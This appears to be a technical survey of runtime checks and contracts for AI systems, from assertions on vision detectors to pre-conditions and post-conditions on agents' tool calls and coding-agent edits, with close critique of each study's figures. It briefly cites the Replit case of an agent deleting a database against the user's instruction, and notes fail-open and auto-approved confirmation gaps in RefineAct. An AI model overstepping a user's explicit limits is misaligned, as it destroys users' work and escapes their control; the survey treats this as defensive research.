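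Kang and colleagues also trained models on the automatic corrections, with no new human labels. The street detector's score rose from 34.4 to 49.9. It had previously been trained on still photographs, so it had a lot to gain from training on video. The driving detector's score rose from 10.6 to 14.1, and accuracy on the heart recordings rose from 70.7% to 72.1%.

*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes hospital software that records whether a clinician agrees with a model's output, along with any corrected label and the reason for uncertainty. Unlike an assertion, this provides the judgment of someone who has examined the image, but it takes up the clinician's time.

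### Learned assertions and language models

Kang, Arechiga and colleagues later used model assertions at a developer of self-driving cars. They report in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) that people found the assertions hard to write and the severity scores hard to set. Their replacement, Fixy, learns the usual size and speed of each kind of object from existing labels and scores how plausible each output is.

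Fixy was also used to find objects that human labellers had missed in a public driving dataset from Lyft. It took the objects that a detection model had found and the labellers had not, and ranked the most plausible ones first. Of its ten highest-ranked suggestions per scene, 69% were real omissions, compared with 32% to 39% for a hand-written consistency assertion. Both results are far below the 88% to 100% in the 2020 paper, where the assertions looked for model errors, so an assertion's precision on one task is a poor guide to its precision on another.

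Fixy looks for model errors by reversing its ranking to put the least plausible outputs first. It found errors even after the researchers removed everything that the flicker, appear and multibox assertions caught. In five scenes, 82% of its top suggestions were correct. Many of the boxes it found stayed on the screen without a gap, so flicker did not flag them, but they changed from frame to frame in ways that real vehicles rarely do.

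Other researchers have applied assertions to language models. *SPADE* (2024) generates assertions from the history of a developer's prompt, because an instruction added later often reflects a fault in earlier outputs. *Semantic Integrity Constraints* (Lee, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lets developers attach conditions to a language model's answers inside a database query, for example that the source data must support the answer.

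Some recent checks use a language model as the judge. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests whether a driving model's planned path matches its written reasoning. The best judge, Claude Opus 5.5, reached an F1 score of 0.82 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). It needed the car's position relative to the lane; without that information, judges raised more false alarms, because a car that follows its lane can still move sideways relative to its earlier heading. Language-model judges can check conditions that are hard to write as code, but their verdicts can be wrong.

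### Errors that stay consistent

In the last row of the flickering-car table, the detector misses a parked car in all five frames. The assertion does not fire because the output never changes. Comparing the output with that of a second model or sensor helps only if the second one identifies the object correctly.

In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in medicine, where they say hospitals commonly leave radiology models unmonitored after installation. They trained five models to detect bleeding in brain scans and compared them with a commercial detector cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The comparison uses only the detector's final answer, so a hospital can run it without access to the product's internals.

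| The five models | Detector correct | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All agree with the detector | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

If any disagreement raises an alarm, the check catches 454 of the 592 wrong readings, or 77%, but only 35% of its alarms are justified. Fang and colleagues therefore flagged a "bleeding" result only when at most two of the five models agreed with it, and a "no bleeding" result only when none did. These stricter thresholds kept false alarms between 0.14% and 1.4%, depending on the result and on how common bleeding was among the patients, but they also let more wrong readings through.

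The 138 scans on which all six models were wrong make up 23% of the detector's errors. If the other five models made unrelated mistakes, each would have to be wrong about 75% of the time to produce that share. More plausibly, the same scans are hard for every model. Most of them showed very faint bleeding or something that looked a lot like bleeding.

Detectors that use different sensors can also miss the same objects. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a LIDAR detector on the same scenes and compared both with human labels for 187,544 objects. An agreement check could flag the 31.0% of objects that exactly one detector missed, but not the 31.2% that both missed. Agreement is more useful close to the car. Within 10 meters, both detectors missed only 5.2% of objects, while exactly one missed 23.9%. Beyond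 50 meters, both missed 58.3%. These figures would change with other detectors, and stronger ones leave fewer objects that both miss.

One alternative is to monitor the detector's internal activity instead of its outputs, since that activity might differ when the detector misses something, even if its bounding boxes look normal. Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor does this over several frames. So far the signal is weak. When they set it to catch 95% of the frames with a missed road user, it also raised an alarm on 76% of the frames without one. Only 918 of their 6,019 test frames contained a miss, so fewer than one in five alarms would flag a real miss.

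## Contracts for tools, written by people or by models

Checks on a vision model mostly compare its outputs with each other, because software can't check whether a detected car is really there. An agent's tools are usually easier to check, because most return named fields, such as a temperature or a list of files, and a contract can state what those fields must contain. But an agent may have many tools. ToolBench, a widely used test for tool-calling agents, draws on 16,464 web services, and hardly anyone would write that many contracts by hand.

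### Filtering tools with a store of facts

*ToolGate*, which appeared in January 2026, shows how an agent can use existing contracts. The system keeps a store of trusted facts, separate from the conversation. Each fact has a key, a value and a type, for example `location`, "New York" and text. The model can read a summary of the store but can't write to it.

A tool's pre-condition is a predicate over the store. Its post-condition is a predicate over the store and the tool's reply. The algorithm uses them like this:

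1. The software fills the store with facts from the user's request.
2. The model either answers the user or asks for a tool and describes what it needs.
3. A search finds the ten tools that fit best, and a small ranking model orders them.
4. The software drops every tool whose pre-condition is false in the store.
5. It generates arguments for the first remaining tool and runs it.
6. If the reply meets the post-condition, the software adds the result to the store and goes back to step 2. Otherwise it discards the reply, bars the tool for the rest of the task and tries the next one.

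If none of the candidates gives an acceptable reply, the task ends in failure.

The paper also describes the filter as a formula. Each tool t has a share of the ranking, rank(t), and the filter turns the shares into probabilities:

p(t) = rank(t) · [Pₜ] / Σ rank(t′) · [Pₜ′]

The bracket is 1 if the tool's pre-condition is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose three tools have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first has a false pre-condition. Its probability drops to 0, and the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. According to the formula, the system then picks a tool at random with these probabilities, but in the pseudocode it goes through the list in order.

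Because of the order of steps 4 and 5, the software tests a pre-condition before the arguments exist, so the pre-condition can't mention them. The refund contract's "amount ≤ total − refunded" would not work here, because there is no amount yet. However, *ToolGate* credits its pre-conditions with catching invented file IDs, so the actual program may check arguments at a point the pseudocode leaves out.

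### A weather question that takes two calls

One worked example in *ToolGate* is the question "What's the weather like in New York today?" The search returns five weather tools, and the system calls two of them.

| Step | Outcome | Store afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The request supplies the first facts | query, location, date |
| First tool, pre-condition: a location exists | true | unchanged |
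| First tool runs | 72 degrees, sunny | unchanged |
| First tool, post-condition: the reply has a temperature, a condition and a humidity | **false**, no humidity | unchanged, tool barred |
| Second tool, pre-condition: a location exists | true | unchanged |
| Second tool runs | 72 degrees, sunny, humidity 65, wind 10, pressure 1013 | unchanged |
| Second tool, post-condition: the same three fields | true | the weather values join the store |

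The model then reads the store and answers the user.

But the first reply had already answered the question. The user never asked about humidity, and the second tool reported the same temperature and sunshine. The rejection was a false alarm, which in this case led to only one extra call.

Barring a tool after a single bad reply can do more harm. Suppose the first tool had returned nothing because the system misspelled the city in its arguments. A second attempt with the right spelling would probably have worked. The prompt includes an instruction to try the same tool with different parameters, but the model can't follow it because the algorithm has removed that tool from the list.

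### Results on ToolBench and MCP-Universe

*ToolGate* compares the method with five others on two benchmarks. ToolBench has one group of single-tool tasks and two of multi-tool tasks. MCP-Universe runs its tasks on live services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The comparison covers three of its six areas, or 118 of its 231 tasks. ToolChain\*, a planner that builds a chain of tool calls, was the best of the other methods. The table gives the share of tasks completed with GPT-5.2, the strongest of the four models tested.

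| Tasks | Best baseline | *ToolGate* |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, one tool | 82.8% | 85.5% |
| ToolBench, several tools, first group | 90.5% | 93.0% |
| ToolBench, several tools, second group | 88.5% | 91.8% |
| MCP-Universe, location navigation | 30.0% | 35.5% |
| MCP-Universe, repository management | 39.4% | 45.5% |
| MCP-Universe, financial analysis | 85.0% | 90.0% |

The gains on MCP-Universe amount to only six or seven more completed tasks out of 118. In repository management, which has 33 tasks, the rise from 39.4% to 45.5% is a rise from 13 completed tasks to 15. In financial analysis, the method completed 36 of 40 tasks instead of 34. The location figures are multiples of one ninetieth, which would fit two runs of 45 tasks each, and the gain there is equivalent to two and a half tasks. On one model, a difference this small could easily be luck. Luck is less likely because the method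 also completed more tasks than the best baseline with each of the other three models, although all four models worked on the same tasks.

For ToolBench, a language model also judged whether each solution was better than one from a simple reference agent. Results on this second measure were less consistent. With GPT-5.2, the paper's text reports a lead of about 4% to 6% over the best baseline, but its table shows leads of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points. In the last ToolBench group, the method scored lower than the baseline with two of the four models, by 7.5 points with DeepSeek V3.2.

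The researchers then removed parts of the contracts and ran the agent again. These are the average success rates with GPT-5.2 over the three MCP-Universe areas:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full contracts | 57.0% |
| No pre-condition checks | 52.5% |
| No post-condition checks | 46.2% |
| Neither | 37.6% |

Removing the post-conditions reduced performance more than twice as much as removing the pre-conditions. This is plausible, because a call that comes too early often returns an error or an empty reply, which a post-condition can still catch. However, the three reduced versions score 41.5%, 33.5% and 26.8% on repository management, and none of these percentages corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 33. They could be averages over several runs, but the paper doesn't mention any. The ranking of the four versions is therefore more credible than the exact differences between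 their scores.

On MCP-Universe, the contracts rejected 29.4% of all tool calls, 17.6% through pre-conditions and 11.8% through post-conditions. More than half of the post-condition rejections were empty replies, often from a service that had reported success. An agent without the check might treat such a silent failure as progress. However, *ToolGate* does not report how many rejections were justified, so the precision of these checks is unknown. An empty reply can be correct, for example when the user asks for unread messages and there are none.

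### Effects that a reply doesn't show

Every post-condition in this design tests the tool's reply, so a refund can pass even if the tool pays it out twice, as described in the first section. When the algorithm rejects a reply, it leaves the store unchanged and continues as if the call had never happened, even though the tool has already run.

This does no harm with a weather service, but it can with email. Suppose the agent has two tools for sending email, and both have the post-condition that the reply contains a message number. The first tool sends the email but leaves the number out of its reply. Because the reply fails the check, the software discards it and calls the second tool, which sends the email again.

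The algorithm treats tools that read and tools that write the same way. For a tool that writes, it would be safer to stop when a post-condition is false, or to read the real state before doing anything else, as a later section describes.

*ToolGate* includes a theorem that every run is safe, but the theorem doesn't cover this problem. The paper defines a step as safe if, whenever the software accepts a reply, the reply meets the post-condition and the software updates the store accordingly. Since the software accepts only replies that meet the post-condition, every step is safe by definition. The theorem also assumes that every contract is sound, meaning that an accepted reply leaves the store well typed and consistent, but a consistent store can still contain false information about the world.

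The store can also go out of date. In another example from the paper, a tool lists the files in a folder, and its post-condition requires the reply to match the list already in the store. If another program has just added a file, the tool returns the correct new list, but the check rejects it.

No post-condition checks the facts taken from the user's request and put in the store. If the software misreads the request and stores the wrong city, the pre-condition "a location exists" is still true.

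### Contracts from documentation and traces

*ToolGate* extracted structured descriptions of the tools from official documentation, but it doesn't explain who or what wrote the conditions. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) had language models write the conditions. Their contracts are simpler than the refund contract. Each one lists the facts a tool needs, the facts it produces, a risk label and sometimes a cost. A calendar tool that changes an appointment might need an event ID, produce an updated event and carry the label "high". Such a contract can require that an amount exists but not that it stays below a limit.

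A model receives evidence about a tool and fills in the lists. Software then translates the model's wording into a fixed vocabulary, so that "event identifier" and "event ID" count as the same fact, and marks answers that don't fit as invalid. Babu and Iyer varied the evidence from the tool's name alone to its full documentation and compared the results with reference contracts for 100 invented tools. The scores below are averages over several models, and the first two columns are F1 scores.

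| Evidence | Facts needed | Facts produced | Whole contract correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 43% |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 44% |
| Also the input and output format | 0.99 | 0.80 | 54% |
| Also documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 51% |

With more text, the models became almost perfect at naming what a tool needs but worse at naming what it produces. Babu and Iyer trace part of the decline to the calendar search tool. Several models inferred that it produces a list of events, which is true for a human reader, but the next tool in the task needs the ID of one particular event. The models also got the risk label wrong for about a third of the tools, which would matter if a harness used the label to decide when to ask a person.

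An execution trace can reveal the missing ID because it records which facts exist before and after a call, and the difference is what the tool produced. With both documentation and traces, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 for facts needed and 0.98 for facts produced, and 77% of its contracts matched the reference completely.

Babu and Iyer next tested whether the remaining errors matter. They used the contracts in a filter that shows the model only the tools the task needs next, and ran it through 283 steps of correct task runs.

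| Source of the contracts | Right tool shown | Wrong tool shown | No tool shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, documentation | 84.1% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.3, documentation | 60.4% | 39.6% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, documentation and traces | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A mistake in one tool's contract can hide another tool. If the post-condition of the calendar search omits the event ID, the pre-condition of the update tool stays false after the search, and the filter never shows the update tool. An incomplete post-condition on one step therefore has the same effect as an overly strict pre-condition on the next. Babu and Iyer call this over-filtering. The opposite error, under-filtering, occurs when the filter shows irrelevant or premature tools.

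The perfect score calls for some caution because the models may have already seen the transitions the test depends on. Most of the traces came from successful reference runs, and the test also follows reference runs. Successful runs are also poor evidence of what a tool requires. If an event ID was present every time the tool worked, the tool may require the ID, or the ID may just have happened to be there. A failed call without the ID would settle the question, but the experiments made little use of failures.

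In the last test, agents carried out 102 tasks with simulated tools. Four models averaged a completion rate of 77.5% when they saw all 100 tools, 99.0% with the reference contracts and 98.0% with the learned ones. The learned contracts also cut the text the models had to process by about 90%. The filter showed the models exactly one tool at each step, so they had little left to choose. A fifth model failed almost every task, even with the reference contracts, and Babu and Iyer left it out of the averages. They recommend that people review learned contracts for tools that send, delete or share things.

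### Contracts from a user's instruction

A contract written for all users of a tool can't include one user's wishes, such as Jason Lemkin's instruction to Replit's agent not to change anything. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) derives the conditions from the user's instruction, with no rules written in advance. The system writes them in Prolog, a language in which programs consist of facts and rules, and the computer answers questions by searching for a proof.

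The system works in three stages, which the paper demonstrates on the instruction "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000." First, GPT-4o-mini turns the instruction into one goal with its details, here the recipient, the amount and the threshold. A Prolog interpreter checks the syntax, and the model gets up to three more attempts if the check fails. Second, a stronger model, o1, breaks the goal into tool calls and gives each one a pre-condition and a post-condition. It also lists dangerous pieces of text, such as `rm -rf /`, a command that deletes everything on a disk. For the transfer, the resulting plan is roughly this:

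```
step 1   check_balance
         before: nothing required
         after:  balance_known

step 2   transfer_money(alice, 500)
         before: balance_known
         after:  transfer_complete
         the user must confirm
```

In the third stage, software intercepts each call the agent proposes. If the agent starts with the transfer, `balance_known` isn't on the software's list of established facts, so the software blocks the call and sends the agent an instruction to check the balance first.

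The threshold has disappeared from these conditions. Step 2 requires the agent to know the balance, but doesn't require the balance to exceed 1,000 dollars. If the account holds 600 dollars, the pre-condition is true and the transfer can go ahead unless the agent or the user notices. The syntax check can't detect this, because the plan is valid Prolog. Batole and colleagues name unfaithful translations as the main threat to their results, but don't report how often these occur.

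Another weakness is that nothing tests the post-conditions. The software adds a step's post-condition to its list when it approves the call, whatever the tool then does. In the Gemini CLI case, it would have recorded "the folder exists" on approving `mkdir`. The list would then have satisfied the move's pre-condition even though the folder did not exist on the disk.

Batole and colleagues use the Replit deletion as their motivating case. In their illustration, the agent proposes `DROP TABLE users`, and a rule against the word "DROP" stops it. According to Hackaday, however, the real operation was a database push, and a push command may not contain that word.

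They tested the system on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools' outputs. The share of runs with a safety violation fell from 77% to 39%, and the average helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. The violation rate stayed highest for agents that handle money (47%) or control home devices (48%). The checks added about 20 seconds to each task.

It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from the checks. One section of the paper says that the agents with and without checks both ran on GPT-4o-mini, but another says that the agent ran on o1. If only the checked agent had the stronger model, the comparison is unfair. Even if both agents used the same model, the checked one also got hints from a plan that o1 had written. A comparison with an unchecked agent that received this plan as text would have separated the effect of the checks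 from the effect of the plan. The paper also doesn't compare the system with AgentSpec, a language for safety rules that people or models can write.

The log of the checks covers 1,081 proposed actions.

| Response | Share of actions |
|---|---|
| Approved | 50.7% |
| Sent back for revision | 27.0% |
| Approved with a confirmation step | 21.4% |
| Rejected as dangerous | 0.9% |

Most of the interventions were for calls made in the wrong order or agents that declared the task finished too early. When a call was returned for revision, the agent produced an acceptable one within three attempts in 68% of cases. The rate was 95% for software development and 51% for home devices.

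When the third attempt fails, the software lets the last proposed action run, unless that action is the final answer. The paper describes no exception to this fail-open rule for actions that the software had rejected as dangerous. The confirmation step is also weaker than it sounds, because the software inserts both the step and a statement of approval into the agent's record, apparently without a real user who could refuse.

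### Conditions that are too strict or too weak

A condition that rejects correct behavior causes false alarms, and one that is too weak to exclude faulty behavior causes misses. The weather contract in *ToolGate* causes both kinds of error. It requires a numeric temperature, a weather condition and a numeric humidity. The first two replies below come from the worked example, and the other two are hypothetical.

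| Reply to the question about New York | Correct reply? | Post-condition |
|---|---|---|
| 72 degrees, sunny | yes | **false** |
| 72 degrees, sunny, humidity 65 | yes | true |
| 72 degrees, sunny, humidity 65, but for Boston | no | **true** |
| 7,200 degrees, sunny, humidity 65 | no | **true** |

Dropping the humidity requirement fixes the first row, and limiting the temperature to a plausible range fixes the last. Boston is harder, because repairing a weak condition can easily make it too strict. The obvious repair, requiring the city in the reply to equal the city in the store, would reject the second tool's correct reply, since the store contained "New York" and the tool replied with "New York, NY".

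A contract's weakness is often harder to see. The paper's contract for a YouTube search requires a list of results in which every video has a title and an address. An empty list meets this contract because it contains no video that lacks either.

Pre-conditions can fail in the same two ways. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) describes a contract that a model wrote for a small Java method. The method swaps a letter between upper and lower case and returns any other character unchanged. The pre-condition was too strict because it excluded characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly. The post-condition only required a lower-case letter to become some capital letter, so a faulty method that turned "b" into "Q" would have passed. A program verifier, which tries to prove that code meets its contract, accepted the contract because the method never violates it.

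A verifier's approval is therefore weak evidence of a contract's quality. Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 contracts that a verifier had accepted. Language models wrote about 95% of them, and two older tools that use no language model produced the rest. Post-conditions were missing from 22.7% of the contracts. In 840 cases, a model had changed the program, usually the body of the method. Only 35.6% of the contracts both held on most correct runs and rejected most wrong outputs.

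*POSTCONDBENCH* measures the two errors on 420 methods from real Python and Java projects. It runs the correct version of each method, and any post-condition that is ever false is too strict. It also runs an average of about 24 faulty versions per method, and the post-conditions are too weak if they don't reject all of them.

| Model | Accepts the correct program | Also rejects every faulty version |
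|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% |

Claude wrote fewer wrong conditions, but a smaller share of its correct ones were strong enough. A short guide to the specification language raised the share of its conditions that were correct to 81.4%, but raised the share of correct ones that were strong enough only to 28.3%. So the guide mostly fixed misuse of the language, and the weak conditions remained.

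The causes resemble the faults in the weather contract. In a sample of 50 faults that the conditions missed, 78% concerned the returned value, where the condition had checked only a special case, a type or a rough range. Of the 50 incorrect sets mentioned in the first section, 34% required something that neither the code nor its description supported, as with the humidity field.

Contracts for an agent's tools may be worse than these figures suggest. The gap between correct and complete conditions was widest when the models saw only a written description of the method, which is often all a developer has when connecting an outside service. Models also did worse on methods that depend on other code in the project. In Python, they wrote complete conditions for 3.5% of these methods on average, compared with 9.0% of the self-contained ones. Newer models may do better in both cases.

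A developer can test a tool's post-condition in much the same way before relying on it. The post-condition should accept every reply that someone has confirmed as correct and reject the faulty replies made by changing one value in each, such as the city or the temperature. Misu and colleagues score wrong rejections and wrong acceptances separately for the pre-condition and the post-condition, so a low score shows which condition to change and whether to loosen or tighten it. When they gave these scores to coding agents as feedback, the agents wrote adequate contracts for more tasks, even when judged on tests they had not seen. The scores depend on the collected examples, though. If the weather tool never returned an empty reply in testing, the developer won't find out how the condition treats one until it happens in use.

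## Checking a coding agent's commands and edits before they run

A contract for a weather service can list the fields each call needs, because every call has the same form. Coding agents, however, do much of their work through the shell, a tool that accepts any command as text. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of agents on realistic tasks, shell tools made up 79.8% of the tool calls. No single pre-condition fits every command, so the harness has to work out the pre-conditions from each command's text. For example, `python report.py` requires the file `report.py` to exist, while `mkdir reports` requires that no folder named `reports` exists yet.

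### Extracting the conditions from a command

*StateMirror*, which appeared in October 2026, does this for agents that fix bugs in Python code. When the model proposes an action, the software holds it and goes through four steps:

1. It puts the action into a standard form, with the command, the current folder, the arguments and any Python code. If the command runs a script, it reads the script too.
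2. It parses the command and the code, and lists the predicates that they take for granted.
3. It tests each predicate with a probe, a small piece of code that reads files and settings but changes nothing.
4. It reports every false predicate as a warning.

No language model takes part in these steps.

Suppose the proposed script contains the line `from dvc import DVC`, which loads `DVC` from the package `dvc`. The software parses the script into a syntax tree, which represents its grammatical structure, and so recognizes the line as an import. It then extracts two predicates and tests them.

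| Predicate | Probe | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `importable(dvc)` | Is there a package named `dvc`? | true |
| `symbol_defined(dvc, DVC)` | Does the package define `DVC` or pass it on from another module? | **false** |

The warning sent to the model lists only the second predicate, which means the package is there but the name is wrong. Without the check, the script would have stopped with an ImportError.

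The same method works for files and for the harness's own tools. Reading a file requires the file to exist, but creating one usually requires only that its parent folder exists. One agent wrote `search_file "ClassDef" 100 1200` to search lines 100 to 1200. The tool expects a file name after the search term, so the probe looked for a file named "100" and found none.

The text of an action doesn't always show what the action requires. If a script assembles a file path while it runs, the software leaves out the predicate about that path. If a probe is inconclusive, the software lets the predicate pass and records the uncertainty. An unknown verdict never stops an action, so the check fails open.

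### What a wrong assumption costs

*StateMirror* examined 4,398 recorded runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, on real bug reports and confirmed 9,595 hallucinated tool calls among 120,801, or about 8%. At least one occurred in 46.6% of the failed runs and 32.3% of the successful ones. Much of this gap is probably because failed runs were longer, averaging about 30 actions compared with 16 for successful runs. The rates per action were closer, at 8.2% in failed runs and 6.2% in successful ones.

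More than 85% of the wrong assumptions concerned files and folders or Python packages and the names inside them. Similarly, in *STAGE-Claw*, missing files, paths or other resources caused 27.3% of failed shell calls and 59.5% of failed file operations.

When SWE-agent recovered from one of these errors, it took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to get the command right. In 30.3% of the episodes, it never tried the command again.

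The researchers found these calls by searching the runs for error messages, so the figures cover only failures that raised an error. In 4,880 of the 9,595 cases, the harness had refused a bad editor command. That refusal was already a pre-condition check, so an earlier check could only have given the model a clearer explanation.

### Accuracy on 2,508 actions

The researchers tested the software on 2,508 actions from failed runs of four coding agents. Human annotators had judged 1,401 of them to be hallucinated tool calls. For comparison, three language models judged the same actions, and a simplified version of the software flagged every predicate it extracted, without probing any of them.

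| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *StateMirror* | 0.940 | 0.722 | 0.817 | 1.5 ms |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.694 | 0.535 | 0.604 | 17.7 s |
| Codex 5.6 Sol | 0.640 | 0.542 | 0.587 | 14.5 s |
| Kimi K3 | 0.771 | 0.445 | 0.565 | 16.8 s |
| Extraction without probes | 0.579 | 0.979 | 0.728 | 0.75 ms |

The last row shows how much the probes contribute. The software flagged 995 of the 1,107 actions that were not hallucinated when it ran without the probes, and 64 when it ran with them.

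The F1 scores are a poor way to compare the model judges, though. More than half of the actions were bad, so a program that flagged all 2,508 actions would have a precision of 0.56, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.72, which is higher than any judge's. The judges also received only a condensed description of the project, while the software could read the files. A judge that could open files would probably do better, but it would take longer and use more tokens.

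The software missed 390 bad calls. In 288 of them (74%), the error arose while it was parsing the action or reconstructing the code that the action would run, so it never formed the predicate that would have been false. Only 13 misses came from the probes and the rules around them. Knowing that a command needs `sales.csv` is harder than checking whether the file exists, because the file name may be an argument to a library function, and the software would have to know what that function does with it. Command-line options cause the same difficulty.

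Reading more code helped little. The software normally checks only the imports in the proposed script. When it also followed the imports of the project files that the script loads, it caught five more bad calls and raised five more false alarms. Going one level further brought the totals to eight bad calls and eleven false alarms.

Many of the 64 false alarms involved files that didn't exist yet. Suppose an agent proposes `python make_data.py && python plot.py data.csv`, where the first script creates the file that the second one reads. The file is missing when the check runs, but it would exist by the time the second script needed it.

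Recall was lower on bad calls from successful runs, at 0.532 over 823 calls. More of these errors depended on values that exist only while the code runs, such as an object that turns out to lack an attribute.

### A live trial on 79 tasks

The software can log its warnings or block the action and ask the model for another. It blocks an action only if an essential predicate is false, such as the existence of a file to be read. It lets an existing test file run even if a package is missing, since the resulting error may be useful to the agent.

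In a live test on 385 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, the software checked 3,829 actions and logged 50 warnings. The flagged actions ran anyway, and 46 of the 50 failed immediately. When the affected tasks were run again with blocking switched on, the software blocked 46 calls, and the agent's first replacement worked in 45 of those cases.

To test the effect on whole tasks, the researchers started with 475 logged runs of an agent using the model Qwen3.8. In 79 of them, the software had found a call it would have blocked. The researchers replayed each of these runs up to that call, blocked it, and let the agent continue.

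| Average per task | Warning logged | Call blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's time | 739 s | 623 s |
| Steps | 56.0 | 52.7 |
| Tokens | 805,000 | 710,000 |
| Tasks solved | 48 of 79 | 48 of 79 |

Blocking reduced time by 15.8% and token use by 11.8% but did not increase the number of tasks solved. This fits the kind of error involved, because without the check, an agent that imports a missing name gets an ImportError, reads it and corrects the line. The check mostly saves it these steps.

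The size of the saving is less certain. The blocked runs are new continuations of the original logged runs, and a model that continues twice from the same point may take different routes anyway. A second continuation without blocking would have shown how much of the difference was due to chance. The saving also applies only to the 79 runs with a warning. It averages about 16,000 tokens per run across all 475 runs.

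Checking a whole command before it runs can prevent damage from an error partway through. If an agent runs `rm -r build && python make_site.py` and the script doesn't exist, the shell deletes the old build folder before Python reports the missing file. A check beforehand would find the problem before anything is deleted.

### Failures that raise no error

Agents are much worse at noticing a wrong result when no error comes with it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) put faults into the tool results that agents received. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. Even 58.8% overstates how well they detect wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials where the call had succeeded.

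Silent failures are also hard to count, since nothing in an ordinary log marks them. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, a September paper, got around this by fixing the correct effect of each action before running it. To test an edit, for example, Althoubi first wrote the file as it should look afterwards, then applied the edit and compared the two. Each trial has one of three outcomes:

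- A success is an action whose effect matches the target.
- A clean failure is an action that the software refuses or that doesn't take effect. The agent finds out and can try again.
- A silent failure is an action that takes effect but misses the target, with no error.

A check that refuses every action has no silent failures but is useless, so Althoubi reports two numbers. Applicability is the share of all proposed actions that the software admits and that have the right effect. The silent rate is the share of admitted actions that go wrong without raising an error. If an agent proposes 100 edits, and the software admits 70 and applies 68 of them correctly, applicability is 68%. If the other two land in the wrong place without raising an error, the silent rate is 2/70, or about 3%.

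The check may also abstain, which means it allows an action, perhaps with a warning, without confirming that the action is acceptable. This suits cases where the evidence is too weak to justify a refusal.

### Edits that land in the wrong place

An agent that edits a file has to specify where the change goes. It can give a line number, quote the text to replace, or name a function. Suppose it reads this file and wants five retries instead of three:

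```
1  TIMEOUT = 30
2  RETRIES = 3
3  BATCH = 50
```

It proposes to replace line 2 with `RETRIES = 5`. Before the edit runs, a colleague adds a comment at the top, which moves every line down by one. The edit now overwrites the wrong line:

```
1  # Settings for the importer
2  RETRIES = 5
3  RETRIES = 3
4  BATCH = 50
```

The timeout is gone, and the number of retries is still three because Python uses the later value. The editing tool still reports success. If the agent had quoted the old text, `RETRIES = 3`, the tool would have found it on its new line and changed it there. If the colleague had changed the 3 to a 4, the tool would have found no match and returned an error.

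Althoubi measured this with 640 edits to 224 Python files. Each edit was written in several formats, and then the file was changed by altering its indentation or by adding or removing lines above the edit.

| How the edit gives its location | Correct, file unchanged | Correct, file changed | Silent failure, file changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quoted text | 100% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring differences in spacing | 100% | 57.1% | 0% |
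| Quoted text, approximate match | 100% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff | 100% | 37.5% to 53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |

A unified diff is a standard format that shows the changed lines with a few unchanged lines around them. The 99.1% figure comes from shifting the file by a single line. Most edits that gave exact text as the location also failed when the file had changed, but they failed cleanly. Edits that gave a function's name as the location could go wrong even when the file had not changed. In 12.7% of cases, the edit replaced another function with the same name.

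The table shows what happens once a file has changed, not how often files change between reading and editing. Models can also get line numbers wrong in an unchanged file. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) found that models struggled to produce precise line numbers even when every line of the code they were given was numbered.

The pre-condition for an edit is that the text it quotes occurs exactly once in the file, because if the text occurs twice, it's unclear which copy to change. In Althoubi's main experiment, the software refused such ambiguous edits. When it applied them to the first match instead, the silent rate for exact text rose from 0% to 2.0%.

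Some widely used tools already enforce the rule that the text to be replaced must appear exactly once in the file. Anthropic's guide *Text editor tool* instructs developers to return an error if the old text has no match or more than one. However, the tool's command for inserting new text takes only a line number, so it can put the text in the wrong place if the file's lines have shifted.

Claude Code's editing tool has the same condition. According to Anthropic, it used to refuse any edit to a file that had changed on disk since the model last read it. This was too strict because a change elsewhere in the file would block a valid edit. Newer versions can accept the edit if the quoted text still matches exactly and unambiguously, and they notify the model that the file contains other changes.

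A tool can also make line numbers safe by checking the line's content. The programmer antirez built an editing tool for a model that runs on his own computer, where generating each token is slow, so he didn't want the model to repeat long passages just to identify them. When the model reads a file, his tool shows each line with its number and a four-character tag computed from its text. To change line 10, the model gives the number and the tag. If the line has changed, its tag will almost always be different and the edit will fail. He considered using one tag for the whole file, which takes fewer tokens, but then any unrelated change would block the edit. He reports faster and more reliable edits but hasn't measured the savings.

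### Refusing an uncertain match

Approximate matching got 97.7% of edits correct in the table. But its silent rate rose to 39.3% on edits that change two separate places in a file, because each place comes with less quoted text to identify it.

Althoubi's remedy, Robust-Apply, is a set of rules for when to accept a match. It refuses if the quoted text is too short. It applies the edit if the text has exactly one match, either exactly or after ignoring spacing. Otherwise it scores the similar passages from 0 to 1 and uses the best one only if two conditions hold:

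best score ≥ 0.90

best score − second-best score ≥ 0.20

If the best passage scores 0.95, the edit goes ahead when the second-best scores 0.60, but the software refuses when it scores 0.80, because the second passage is then too similar to rule out.

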